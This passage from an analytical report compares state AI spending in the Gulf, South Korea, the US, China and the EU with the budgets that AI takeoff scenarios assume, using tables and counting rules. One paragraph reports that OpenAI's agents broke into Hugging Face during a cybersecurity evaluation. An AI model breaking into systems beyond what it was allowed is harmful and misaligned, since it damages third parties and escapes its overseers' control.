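| Kuwait | $9 billion over five years | Helix, xScale | None known | 1.1% |

The pledges are a poor guide to spending on AI. The Emirati pledge also covers energy and manufacturing. It averages $140 billion a year, a quarter of the country's GDP and 14 times what MGX plans to invest. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, said in May 2026 that the country had already invested a trillion dollars, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). Money on that scale can only come from savings, and reinvested profits may count towards the total.

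Savings also explain the high shares of GDP. QIA's assets are more than two and a half times Qatar's annual GDP, so moving 1% of them into AI would amount to 2.6% of GDP without a new tax or a cut in any ministry's budget. MGX's $10 billion a year is more than twice Apollo's peak as a share of GDP, but the biggest American technology companies spend that much on computing clusters in five or six days.

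### Licences from Washington

Gulf data centres are limited by money and by the US government, which decides how many advanced American chips they may import. The Straits Times reports that, in return for chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres. The campus and a framework between the two governments were announced in May 2025, but the Commerce Department authorised the first large sales to G42 and Humain only that November, allowing each company the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. By May 2026 a first batch had reached the UAE.

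Humain's first 6,000 Nvidia chips need 14 MW, or about 2.3 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 35,000 chips allowed would use 82 MW, less than half of the 200 MW due in Abu Dhabi in 2026. Filling 5 GW would take more than 2 million chips. Later approvals, or chips that Oracle imports under its own licence, could make up the difference, but each needs American consent. Parts of Humain's Nvidia plan also aren't final, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

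### War and oil money in 2026

Iran's war with the United States and Israel began in February 2026. In March, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising its campus plan. They said the first phase would continue with more protection, but the rest would probably become a network of smaller sites, some underground.

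Khazna had said in August that the war caused no delivery delays, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). Khazna has a commercial interest in saying so because it has capacity to sell, but the equipment for the first buildings was already on site when the war started, so its claim is compatible with the Reuters account. The later 4 GW are less certain. Each extra site needs its own grid connection, backup power and air defence, and splitting up the chips makes them less useful for large training runs.

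Gulf investment abroad continued during the war. MGX bought more Anthropic shares and Kuwait helped found Helix, which Semafor's *Kuwait joins AI infrastructure race with $10B venture* described as a sign that Gulf investors were undeterred.

The effect of oil revenue is harder to isolate. War can raise the oil price while cutting the amount a country exports, and a fund with large savings can keep investing through a bad year. A shortage would most likely appear at Humain, since it aims to rely less on its shareholders' money and now has Aramco as a second shareholder. But with its $51 billion target, Humain would need outside finance even if oil revenue were high.

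### Whose mobilization is it?

MGX, an Emirati state fund, owns parts of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. This looks more like investment than state mobilization. A government trying to build the most powerful AI would have little reason to finance three foreign rivals, but an investor who can't tell which company will win has good reason to. A minority stake also doesn't let the UAE direct a company's compute. There is still a case for counting MGX's purchases of new shares as mobilization, because the UAE's national security adviser chairs the fund and the government wants to move the economy from oil to AI.

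The Anthropic purchases are even harder to describe as American mobilization. Washington didn't supply the money, and MGX joined the $65 billion round in May 2026, less than three months after the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic had at first refused Gulf money on national security and moral grounds, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). When Anthropic later listed its shares, Bloomberg reported orders for nearly seven times the number on offer, so other investors would probably have bought MGX's portion. These purchases are best treated as ordinary investment rather than mobilization by any government.

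The UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's American sites in return for chips. The US government thus used its export licences to steer Emirati state money into American compute, much as it used tariffs to obtain Japanese money for the Ohio power plant. At the Abu Dhabi campus, by contrast, the Emirati state supplies land, power and capital for computing at home. This is mobilization, but it can proceed only as fast as the US government approves the chips.

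### The Gulf in one row

| Headline | Legally committed | Paid out | Annual average | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About $2.9 trillion pledged to the US, mostly not for AI | At least $12.3 billion | At least $11.6 billion | $3.2 billion to $15 billion | 0.15% to 0.7% |

The committed and paid sums cover only Kuwait's $9 billion and the Saudi money, because the other funds publish too little. The low average includes the grant equivalent of the Saudi loans, a fifth of Qatar's incentives, and Aramco's $2.6 billion, which is counted at face value because no outside buyer set the price. The high average adds share purchases by MGX and KIA, which the counting rules normally leave out. It includes outside investors' money in MGX but nothing for QIA's stakes, so it could be too high or too low.

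## Whether DeepSeek-R1 and later surprises raised state spending

Many of the programmes in the country sections became public within the same few weeks. News of the Chinese AI fund, Stargate, France's investment pledges and InvestAI came between 20 January and 11 February 2025, and Bank of China announced its credit line at about the same time. DeepSeek also released R1 on 20 January. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* describes R1 as a high-performance model built at a small fraction of OpenAI's costs. A week after the release, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, a loss of $588.8 billion in market value (Inquirer's *DeepSeek upends AI*, 2025).

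Investors clearly reacted to R1. It matters for takeoff scenarios whether governments did too, because Davidson, with his wake-up, and Aschenbrenner, with his political shock, both assume that surprising AI makes someone spend much more.

### Four tests

A capability surprise probably caused a jump in state spending if the decision passes four tests:

- **Timing.** The government decided after the surprise.
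- **Novelty.** It had not already planned the spending.
- **Size.** The sum is larger than the earlier trend would have produced.
- **Attribution.** Officials named the surprise as a reason.

Attribution is the weakest evidence, because a minister who already wanted a bigger budget has good reason to cite a scare. Size is the hardest to check, because checking it requires several years of budgets that count the same things. Even a decision that passes all four tests could have had another cause at the same time.

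### The decisions around R1

| Date | Decision | After R1? | Not already planned? | Above trend? | Officials cited R1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Japan's 10 trillion yen plan | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |
| Reported 20 January 2025 | Chinese AI fund | No | No | Unclear | No |
| 21 January | Stargate | By one day | No | Private money | None known |
| Late January | Bank of China's 1 trillion yuan | Unclear | Probably not | Probably not | None known |
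| 30 January | India's call for home-grown models | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Yes |
| Early 2025 | India's larger AI budget | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| 11 February | InvestAI | Yes | Partly | Mostly private money | None known |
| 1 May | South Korea's extra AI budget | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

The Chinese fund already existed when R1 came out. Cao, in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*, links it instead to export controls that Washington had tightened days before the fund was set up. But two ministries and the Big Fund are unlikely to have created a 60 billion yuan fund in a few days. Earlier rounds of export controls, which began in 2022, are a more plausible cause.

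Wccftech reported Bank of China's pledge alongside the fall in American technology shares, which made the pledge look like a response. But the bank's annual report for 2024 lists the AI plan among that year's work, so the bank had probably prepared it before R1. Its loans to "strategic emerging industries", an official category, grew by 26% in 2024 to 2.47 trillion yuan, an increase of about 510 billion. The AI pledge averages 200 billion yuan a year, so the bank could meet it without lending any faster.

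Stargate's partners had begun building in Texas before R1's release in January 2025. Japan's chip decisions of early 2025 carried out a plan made two months before R1. InvestAI is more plausibly a response, since the Commission launched it three weeks after R1 and the gigafactories were a new idea. However, the Paris summit where it was launched had been planned since 2024, and the EU's own contribution came largely from existing programmes.

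The Diplomat's *India's AI Awakening* (2025) credits R1 with a nearly fourfold rise in the IndiaAI Mission's budget, from about $66 million in 2024–25 to about $240 million in 2025–26. But the mission dates from March 2024, and its $1.25 billion over five years averages $250 million a year. The increase therefore only brought the budget up to about the rate the government had already planned.

R1 seems to have had more effect on what India chose to build. On 30 January the government invited Indian companies to propose their own large models, which settled a long debate about whether the country should build them. It also raised its target for available GPUs from 10,000 to more than 18,000.

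### South Korea brings its plans forward

South Korea provides the strongest evidence that DeepSeek-R1 raised state spending. On 4 February 2025, lawmakers from the opposition Democratic Party held an emergency meeting on the "DeepSeek shock" (The Asia Business Daily, *Up to 5 Trillion Won Sought*). Ha Jungwoo, who ran AI research at the internet company Naver, told them that DeepSeek's published training cost left out trial and error. He said a single failed run could cost billions of won, so South Korean developers needed far more computing power before they could afford to experiment.

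The National Assembly then approved an extra AI budget of 1.9 trillion won ($1.4 billion), according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Supplementary Budget of 1.9 Trillion Won Finalized*. About 1.8 trillion won of that was for buying 10,000 GPUs and renting 3,000 more. The ministry announced the result on 1 May, 101 days after R1's release.

Much of this was not new. The government had announced a National AI Computing Centre in November 2024, and a week before R1 The Asia Business Daily reported that it was part of the science ministry's plan for 2025. A ruling-party lawmaker said that the two main parties had agreed in 2024 on 1.2 trillion won more for AI infrastructure (The Asia Business Daily's *Ruling Party and Government*, 2025). The final budget apparently left out that increase. R1 added only about 0.7 trillion won ($530 million) if the 1.2 trillion would have been restored anyway,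 but it could account for the whole 1.9 trillion if not.

The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, supported the more modest reading. He wanted the government to acquire 30,000 GPUs by early 2027 at the latest, instead of by 2030 as it had intended. Because the money was already in the plans, he said, this was "just bringing it forward", The Asia Business Daily reported. But the novelty test is too strict in this respect, because four years is a long time in a short takeoff and a surprise that only moves spending forward could still matter a great deal.

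South Korean officials were also reacting to other countries' announcements, and they cited figures that were mostly private money to argue for public spending. At the February meeting, lawmaker Choi Minhee contrasted the 1 trillion won the government was requesting with the 700 trillion Trump was proposing, presumably Stargate's $500 billion. The ministry for small businesses likewise cited large private investments in the United States, the EU and France, according to Smart City Korea (2025).

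### A reason to spend less

R1 was not an obvious reason to spend more. Fortune (2025) reported that Trump said DeepSeek's innovations were "good because you don't have to spend as much money". India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praised DeepSeek for showing that smaller companies with limited funds could compete. Investors sold Nvidia shares for a similar reason, since cheaper models might need fewer chips.

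Many commentators compared R1 to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 alarmed the United States into spending more on space and science. The French think tank Ifri (2025) calls the comparison superficial, arguing that the developer's nationality caused more alarm than the model did. It points out that American researchers had built a reasoning model for less than $50 with almost no public reaction. If Ifri is right, the response to R1 partly shows how governments react to a rival's success, and is a poor guide to how they would react to the same advance from an American company.

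### Did budgets change, or only announcements?

South Korea publishes enough figures to compare several years, although the definition of AI spending changes along the way.

| Budget | AI spending | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | over 1.2 trillion won | 15.8% |
| 2025, original | 1.8 trillion won (narrow definition) or 3.3 trillion (broad) | 25% (narrow) |
| 2025, with additions | 5.7 trillion won | 71% on the original |
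| 2026 | 9.9 trillion won | 75% |
| 2027 | about 16.5 trillion won | 67% |

The 25% figure comes from Silicon UK's *South Korea To Buy 10,000 GPUs For National AI Hub*, and the broad 2025 figures come from The Asia Business Daily's *AI Budget Set at 10 Trillion Won for 2026* (2025). MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025) gives the 2026 total. The 2027 total is an estimate based on Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* (2026), which puts the science ministry's 9.4 trillion won at 57% of all government AI spending. This estimate is consistent with the 67% increase given in Yoo (2026), *South Korea eyes sharp boost in AI, future-tech funding*.

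The trend clearly broke in 2025. R1 came out that January, and in June voters elected Lee Jae Myung president on a promise to invest in AI. The Assembly approved the 1.9 trillion won before the election, so Lee's presidency can't explain it. But his government drafted the 2026 budget, and Reuters' *South Korea to boost budget spending in bid to spur AI-led growth* (2025) presents that budget as part of his growth policy. The two causes are hard to separate because Lee's party had held the "DeepSeek shock" meeting.

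The Assembly's budget office found that officials had allocated money for 2026 before working out detailed plans, and that some projects had skipped the usual feasibility studies. This haste is consistent with government alarm, but also with a new president keeping a promise.

Elsewhere, announcements changed more than budgets. India's increase followed a plan from 2024, and part of Japan's increase came from moving chip support out of supplementary budgets into the regular one. In the United States, the largest sums still come from the CHIPS Act of 2022, and the only clearly new AI science money since R1 is the $265 million in the 2025 budget law. China doesn't publish a comparable spending series.

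### After ChatGPT

ChatGPT did not cause a surge in South Korean AI spending. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and the first South Korean budget drafted after that was the one for 2024. That budget raised AI spending by 15.8%, The Asia Business Daily reported in September 2023 in *Kim Byung-hwan, Deputy Minister of Economy and Finance, "Investing 1.2 Trillion Won*, even though the government cut its overall research budget that year. AI spending rose by 25% the following year, although no comparable surprise came before that increase.

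Governments may also have responded more slowly. India approved its AI mission 16 months after ChatGPT, and China set up Big Fund III after 18. But the Big Fund's three phases began in 2014, 2019 and 2024, so the third followed the existing five-year interval. It was 69% larger than the second, which was 47% larger than the first. ChatGPT may have contributed to the faster growth, but the export controls of 2022 and 2023 are at least as likely a reason, since the fund mainly buys shares in chipmakers.

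Governments reacted to ChatGPT more with rules and new institutions than with spending. Biden's 2023 order, which required developers to report their safety tests, and Britain's new AI Safety Institute both cost far less than a chip factory.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find serious software flaws normally uncovered only by the world's best hackers. Because of the risk, Anthropic gave it only to selected companies, through its Project Glasswing programme.

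American officials responded by calling meetings and trying to get access to the model. The Straits Times' *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic’s powerful Mythos* reports that the treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called a meeting on the day of the disclosure. A week later the White House budget office told departments that it was preparing safeguards to let them use Mythos, though the Pentagon had banned Anthropic's models in March. In May a Pentagon official called the model "a watershed moment for all of us", and officials asked for closer partnerships with industry (MeriTalk's *Federal Officials*).

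Federal agencies gained access to Anthropic's Mythos slowly. In June, technology chiefs at several agencies still lacked clear White House direction on adopting it, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). By July, the federal cybersecurity agency was reportedly using Mythos to check government code (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*).

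The Pentagon's request for $46 billion of AI computing also dates from April 2026, but a department can't draw up a budget of that size in a few days. Mythos may still help persuade Congress to approve some of it.

South Korea's government started in much the same way. The presidential National Security Office ordered an emergency response in April, Digital Today reported. The science ministry sent security guidelines to companies and asked to join Project Glasswing. Its vice minister said the next year's budget should include stronger security, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Actively Seeking Participation in "Project Glasswing"*.

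South Korean government funding followed within eight months. In July the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, estimated that a model in Mythos's class would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs, costing roughly 3.5 trillion won. South Korean developers were each getting government support equivalent to 500 to 735 GPUs. He compared frontier models to nuclear weapons, but said nothing had been decided yet (The Korea Times' *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). On 1 September the cabinet approved a budget that included 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 GPUs, according to Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026).

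A project document that Money Today (2026) obtained through a lawmaker's office lists the cost as 3.85 trillion won ($2.9 billion) for 140 server racks of 72 GPUs each. That is about 380 million won per GPU, more than three times what the government paid in 2025, so an estimate of 1.1 trillion won based on 2025 prices is far too low. The Assembly left the science ministry's AI funding intact when it passed the budget in December, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026).

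This purchase meets the four tests better than anything that followed R1. The government decided on it after Mythos, and the minister used Mythos to explain how many GPUs the country needed. The GPUs are in addition to 52,000 others, and the amount of money is 2.4 times what the Assembly approved for GPU purchases in May 2025.

The total AI budget, however, will grow by 67% in 2027, slightly less than the year before, which suggests that Mythos changed what the government bought more than how much it spent. The figures also fit another reading, that growth would otherwise have slowed. Without the GPU purchase, the AI budget would have risen by only about 28%, if nothing else had taken its place. The direct defence against a model like Mythos, a South Korean security model, will cost 70 billion won, less than 2% of the price of the GPUs.

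### The Hugging Face breach and GPT-6 Astra

Two more surprises followed in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber risk under the company's safety rules.

Neither event can have prompted the South Korean purchase. Kim and Han (2026) reported on 2 July that officials were already considering buying 10,000 GPUs, and the cabinet approved the budget on the day of Astra's rating.

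In Washington, the voluntary White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force, a coordinating body, came within five weeks of the rating, but neither brought any funding. The force is tasked with reviewing how agencies learn of AI-related hacks, which is plausibly a response to the breach. It is still too early to expect federal funding, because the Trump administration published its fiscal 2027 request in April. The first regular budget that officials could draft with both events in mind is for fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027.

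### Slow budgets and other causes

The same delay could make a response to R1 hard to detect. South Korea's 2026 budget was the first regular budget its government drafted after R1, and the money became available almost a year after the model's release. The Pentagon published its $46 billion request 15 months after R1, about as long as a large new programme might take to get from an idea to a budget line. In China, state-backed investors bought into DeepSeek itself in 2026, when it first accepted outside money.

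These cases pass the timing test, but the longer the delay, the harder it is to identify the cause. By April 2026 the Pentagon had also seen a year of faster models, Chinese competition and much larger private investment. The four tests are therefore better at detecting quick reactions than slow ones, and failing them doesn't show that R1 had no effect.

Trade rivalry and export controls explain much of the Chinese spending on chips without reference to surprises such as DeepSeek-R1. Lim (2025), in *South Korea wants to stockpile 10,000 GPUs*, reports that South Korea's acting president also saw AI as a competition between countries, not just companies. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, point to another worry, that Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government could cut off access to the best models.

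The chip boom also gave South Korea the money to spend on AI. Higher tax receipts let the government propose 12.8% more spending for 2027 while the expected deficit fell to 0.1% of GDP, according to Jun (2026), in *Gov't bets big on AI, chips to break low-growth cycle*. The GPU purchase is about 2% of the extra revenue the government expects. The boom comes largely from demand for AI, so AI progress can raise a government's AI budget through tax receipts even if no model surprises officials.

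A state wake-up would mean a lasting change in spending growth. South Korea comes closest, with an AI budget that reaches five times its original 2025 level by 2027 on the broad definition. But South Korea is only one country, and its chip revenues are unusually large, so its budget is weak evidence of how others would behave. The United States and China also matter more to most takeoff scenarios. China could have raised AI spending sharply without publishing the figures. In the United States, the next evidence will be the fiscal 2028 request and what Congress does with the $46 billion.

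## How the commitments compare with the scenarios in scale, pace and control

Governments in the United States, China, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the EU and the Gulf together commit between $40 billion and $132 billion a year to AI and chips, with a central estimate of $74 billion. Matching the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would cost the United States alone about $122 billion a year.

### The combined table

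The conversions use exchange rates from 3 December 2026. *South Korean won up, Philippine peso down among Asian currencies* (Sunny, 2026) gives 160.8 yen, 1,320 won and 33 Taiwan dollars to the US dollar. *Market exchange rates in China* (Xinhua, 2026) gives 6.71 yuan to the dollar, and its euro rate implies that a euro is worth $1.08. The date matters most for South Korea because the won rose 9% against the dollar in 2026, so a budget fixed in won converts to 9% more dollars than it did in January.

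The GDP figures for the United States, China and Japan are IMF forecasts for 2026, published in October. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) gives $32.64 trillion for the United States and $21.55 trillion for China, and Jiji Press' *Japan Projected to Rank 6th in 2027 GDP, behind India, U.K* gives $4.34 trillion for Japan. The others are rounded: $20.5 trillion for the EU, $2.2 trillion for the four Gulf states, $2.05 trillion for South Korea and $0.9 trillion for Taiwan. The American figure may be slightly low, because BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) has since raised the estimate of third-quarter growth, but the change is too small to affect the shares.

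All amounts are in billions of dollars, and the low, central and high columns are per year.

| | Headline | Legally committed | Low | Central | High | Central, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 660 | 37.2 | 8.1 | 20.4 | 32.7 | 0.06% |
| China | 507 | 66.2 | 6.6 | 21.0 | 59.7 | 0.10% |
| Japan | 62 | 23.6 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0.13% |
| South Korea | 1,364 | 15.3 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 0.60% |
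| Taiwan | 6 | Voted yearly | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 0.24% |
| European Union | 309 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 0.015% |
| Gulf states | 2,900 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 9.1 | 15.0 | 0.42% |
| Total | 5,808 | 167.7 | 39.8 | 73.7 | 132.1 | 0.09% |

The low and high columns come from the ranges in the country rows, with two changes for the United States. The low figure counts only the Energy Department's awards for the Genesis Mission, and the high figure assumes that the chip tax credit costs three times CBO's estimate. The central figure is the midpoint of the range, except for China, where it is SCCEI's $21 billion, the only estimate that traces the money to individual firms. SCCEI's data end in 2023, so the true figure may now be higher. Using the midpoint of the Chinese range instead would add $12 billion to the total.

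Governments have legally committed about 3% of the headline total. Half of the headline total is Gulf pledges to the United States, which mostly aren't for AI, but leaving the Gulf out only raises the legally committed share to 5%. Some of the headline money is also counted twice, because the Emirati pledge overlaps with Stargate. Only the American chip programme ($13.1 billion) and the Gulf ($11.6 billion) have usable figures for money paid out.

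### Which counting rules move the total

| Change to the counting rules | Central total, a year |
|---|---|
| None | $73.7 billion |
| Leave out chip subsidies | $55.6 billion |
| Leave out all share purchases | $44.2 billion |
| Count all share purchases at the price paid | $81.4 billion |
| Double all Chinese spending to allow for lower prices | $94.7 billion |
| Double only the fifth of Chinese spending that isn't on equipment | $77.9 billion |

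Leaving out chip subsidies cuts the total by a quarter. The central figure falls by about half for the United States and by two thirds for Japan. South Korea's falls by less than a fifth, because its budget for AI itself averages about $10 billion over 2026 and 2027. China's figure doesn't change, since SCCEI already counts only firms related to AI.

The rule for counting share purchases matters most, and the main table applies it unevenly. The table counts Chinese state funds at face value because their terms are secret, but leaves out the American stake in Intel because the government paid no more than the market price. If the Chinese funds also paid market prices, their grant equivalent would be zero and China's central figure would disappear. Counting every purchase at the price paid would add $1.8 billion a year for Intel and $5.9 billion for the Gulf funds, and would come closer to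 measuring state mobilization.

**Chinese prices.** Many things cost less in China, so a yuan buys more there than it would if exchanged for dollars and spent in the US. Economists correct for this with purchasing power parity, which roughly doubles Chinese spending in dollar terms. The full correction is too large for AI because, although building workers are cheaper in China, advanced chips and the machines that make them mostly sell at world prices. If equipment is 80% of the cost, as in the Bank of America estimate for data centres, the correction applies to the other 20% and adds only $4 billion. The correction also leaves the spending almost unchanged as a share of China's GDP, because it raises GDP too.

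None of these changes, made one at a time, brings the central total for all seven up to $122 billion.

### Two American programmes against the Manhattan Project

| Step | Genesis Mission | CHIPS Act factory grants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $5 billion | $39 billion |
| Years | 2 | 5 |
| Per year | $2.5 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Share of US GDP | 0.008% | 0.024% |
| Share of $122 billion | 2.0% | 6.4% |
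| Share of $122 billion if spent in one year | 4.1% | 32% |

The last row is deliberately too generous, but the Genesis Mission still reaches only 4% of the sum that Berg and Ho give for a project the size of the Manhattan Project, and 2% of their Apollo figure. The factory grants reach 32%, but the Commerce Department has taken four years to pay out $13.1 billion, and most of the factories don't make AI chips.

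The whole American effort comes to 17% of the Manhattan figure on the central estimate and 27% on the high one. If Congress approved the $46 billion for AI computing in the Pentagon's pending request and the Pentagon spent it in a year, the central estimate would rise to $66 billion, just over half of the Manhattan figure.

The high estimate of Chinese government AI spending is half of the roughly $120 billion that AI 2027 implies for 2027, and the central estimate is about a sixth. Aschenbrenner's forecast is the furthest from actual commitments. He expects Congress to approve trillions of dollars, but American commitments so far total less than $40 billion.

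Only South Korea and the Gulf states have matched the Manhattan Project as a share of GDP. South Korea's chip industry is unusually large for its economy, and the Gulf figure includes investments that Gulf funds expect to sell at a profit. Neither South Korea nor the Gulf states are trying to win a race to superintelligence, which is the purpose of the spending in the American scenarios.

### Company money is ten times larger

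Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft told investors in late October and finds that they expect combined capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. That is well above the $670 billion that Phillips-Robins and colleagues gave in June for the biggest technology companies. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. At that rate, nine days of their spending equals the central estimate of annual US government AI spending.

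The midpoint, $730 billion, is six times the Manhattan figure, three times the Apollo figure and ten times the central public total for all seven economies. But not all of it is for AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in spending in the third quarter, and much of the rest goes to things like warehouses.

To exclude non-AI spending, we can use what the same four companies spent in 2022, before the AI boom, which Wachter and Wachter (2026) put at about $150 billion in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. If none of that was for AI and the companies still spend as much on other things, about $580 billion would remain, still more than twice the Apollo figure. Some of this money pays for data centres outside the United States, so dividing it by American GDP overstates the domestic effort, but not by enough to change the comparison.

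The gap between company and state spending is much smaller in China. Capital Group forecasts that the large Chinese technology companies will spend $118 billion in 2026, which is two to six times what the state spends, depending on the estimate of state spending. In the United States the ratio is 36 on the central estimate.

### Has private money replaced the state or only postponed it?

Private companies may be replacing the state as the main source of AI funding. Aschenbrenner's scenario relied on Congress because he doubted that private money could reach the trillions. Wachter and Wachter estimate that five companies, the four above and Oracle, will spend $1.09 trillion in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks four companies are likely to spend a trillion. A government spending at Apollo's peak share would add about $260 billion, or a quarter of the companies' projected spending.

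The case for postponement starts with the companies' falling free cash flow, which is the money left after running costs and capital expenditure. For the four companies together, it fell 70% to $62 billion over the year to September, and it was negative in the third quarter for all of them except Microsoft. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and that Meta is considering raising $95 billion. The four lost $900 billion in market value the day after they published their results. Wachter and Wachter warn that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with the spending.

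If investors lose patience, the companies may well ask Washington for help, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it requested a tax credit for data centres. A rescue would begin with AI earning less than investors had hoped, whereas Davidson's wake-up and Aschenbrenner's political shock both begin with AI proving more capable than people had thought. A government could still demand control in return for a rescue, and the Intel deal shows that the current US government might.

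In the United States, private money has probably replaced the state as the main funder of AI, for as long as investors stay willing. It hasn't replaced anything else the state does in the scenarios, since spending doesn't give a company the power to order its rivals to hand over their chips.

### Public budgets grow more slowly and pay late

Wachter and Wachter put growth in the five companies' capital expenditure at 51% in 2024, 69% in 2025 and a forecast 98% in 2026. Of the governments that publish comparable figures, only South Korea has come close. Its AI budget grew by 75% in 2026 and will grow by 67% in 2027. China's Big Fund grew by about 11% a year between its second and third phases. In the United States, Congress approved the chip money once, in 2022, and gave the Energy Department's Office of Science 0.1% more in 2026 than in 2025. A fixed sum shrinks relative to an economy growing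 at 6% a year in current dollars.

Payment adds a further delay.

| Programme | Start | Money moves | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act factory grants | Law signed, August 2022 | December 2024 | 28 months |
| EU gigafactories | Announced February 2025 | Perhaps 2028 | About 3 years |
| South Korea's 13,000 GPUs | Extra budget, May 2025 | By the end of 2025 | Up to 8 months |
| Pentagon AI computing | Requested April 2026 | No vote by early December 2026 | At least 7 months |
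| Intel stake | Agreed 22 August 2025 | 27 August 2025 | 5 days |

Private builders can be much faster than the two slowest programmes in the table. OpenAI's site in Abilene had power for its first phase after 13 months, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and by December 2025 it was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. At that point, the European Commission had not yet opened its call for gigafactory bids.

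The Intel payment was fast because Congress had approved the money three years earlier. If takeoff lasted three years, Davidson's median, a programme as slow as the CHIPS Act would make its first payment when takeoff was more than three quarters over. If it lasted ten months, only South Korea's purchase would have arrived in time. A government that wants to act during a short takeoff therefore needs money that its legislature has already approved, or powers that don't require money.

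Some of the dates in the scenarios have already passed. Berg and Ho's timetable needed Apollo-sized spending from late 2024. Companies have spent that much, but nobody has pooled the money. In AI 2027, China nationalizes AI research in mid-2026. In reality, state-backed investors bought less than 5% of DeepSeek that year. Aschenbrenner's window, late 2026 to 2028, is just opening. The next American decisions that could count as evidence are the Super Intelligence Force's report, due around 1 February 2027, and the fiscal 2028 budget.

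The scenario *a 2032 takeoff story*, posted on the forum LessWrong, is closer to what China has done. In it, China responds between 2026 and 2028 by pushing much harder to develop its own lithography machines, the equipment that prints circuits on chips. The Big Fund and the draft rule that 80% of data-centre technology must be Chinese also aim to replace foreign suppliers, but the match is weak because China has pursued that aim since at least 2014.

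### Control in the United States

Berg and Ho define a national project by three features: government initiation, investment on the scale of the Apollo program, and consolidation. The United States has the first two, but not in the same project. The government started the Genesis Mission, which is very small. Total investment in compute has passed Apollo's share of GDP, but companies decided to make it. Consolidation is missing, as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI still train their models on separate clusters and compete for chips and electricity.

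Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, provides a stricter test. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) published about 30 questions precise enough for forecasters to be proved wrong, including whether the United States or China would create a public AI "Manhattan Project". Under the rules of Manifold's *[Carlini questions] US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, a government meets the test if it invests at least $10 billion in a single project aimed at AI, nationalizes a lab worth more than that, or forces several labs to merge. Grants scattered among many researchers don't count.

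- **Genesis Mission:** It fails on both size and form. Its $5 billion comes from more than 15 agencies, and the Energy Department chose the first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, as Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reports.
- **Intel:** The $11.1 billion that Intel called the government's total investment is large enough, and it went to one company. But Intel makes general-purpose chips and isn't an AI lab, and the government owns only a tenth of it.
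- **The Ohio power plant:** This is the hardest case. The government will own a $33.3 billion plant whose main purpose is to power AI data centres. The money is Japanese, however, and lenders have approved only $5.9 billion of it.
- **The Pentagon's AI Arsenal:** At $29.5 billion, it would probably pass if Congress paid for it. It is still only a request.

The United States hasn't crossed Carlini's threshold, but it could do so with one vote in Congress. In April 2025, traders on Manifold, who bet with play money, gave a 49% chance that one of the two countries would cross it by 2027. Play-money odds are weak evidence, and these are old, but the AI Arsenal makes them look more plausible than the Genesis Mission does.

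### Control in China

China comes closer on the first feature, because the state started its largest funds and directs where much of the venture capital goes. It also passes on total investment, since its large technology companies are forecast to invest $118 billion, or 0.55% of Chinese GDP. That is above the Manhattan Project's share of US GDP before adding any state money. Like the United States, China fails on consolidation, because Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek run their own clusters and local governments have spread state-backed data centres across the country.

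The national AI fund falls just short of Carlini's $10 billion threshold. Its 60 billion yuan is worth $9.0 billion at December's exchange rate, or about $18 billion after adjusting fully for Chinese prices. Even at the higher figure, it wouldn't qualify, because it buys stakes in many companies instead of funding a single project. Big Fund III is five times the threshold but invests mostly in chipmakers. DeepSeek is worth far more than $10 billion, but the state holds too little of it for it to count as nationalized.

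The draft data-centre plan, a single network costing about $298 billion over five years, would easily exceed the threshold if Beijing approved it. Even if the state paid only a tenth of the cost, its share would be nearly three times the threshold.

### Secret budgets, open-ended tax credits and influence that costs nothing

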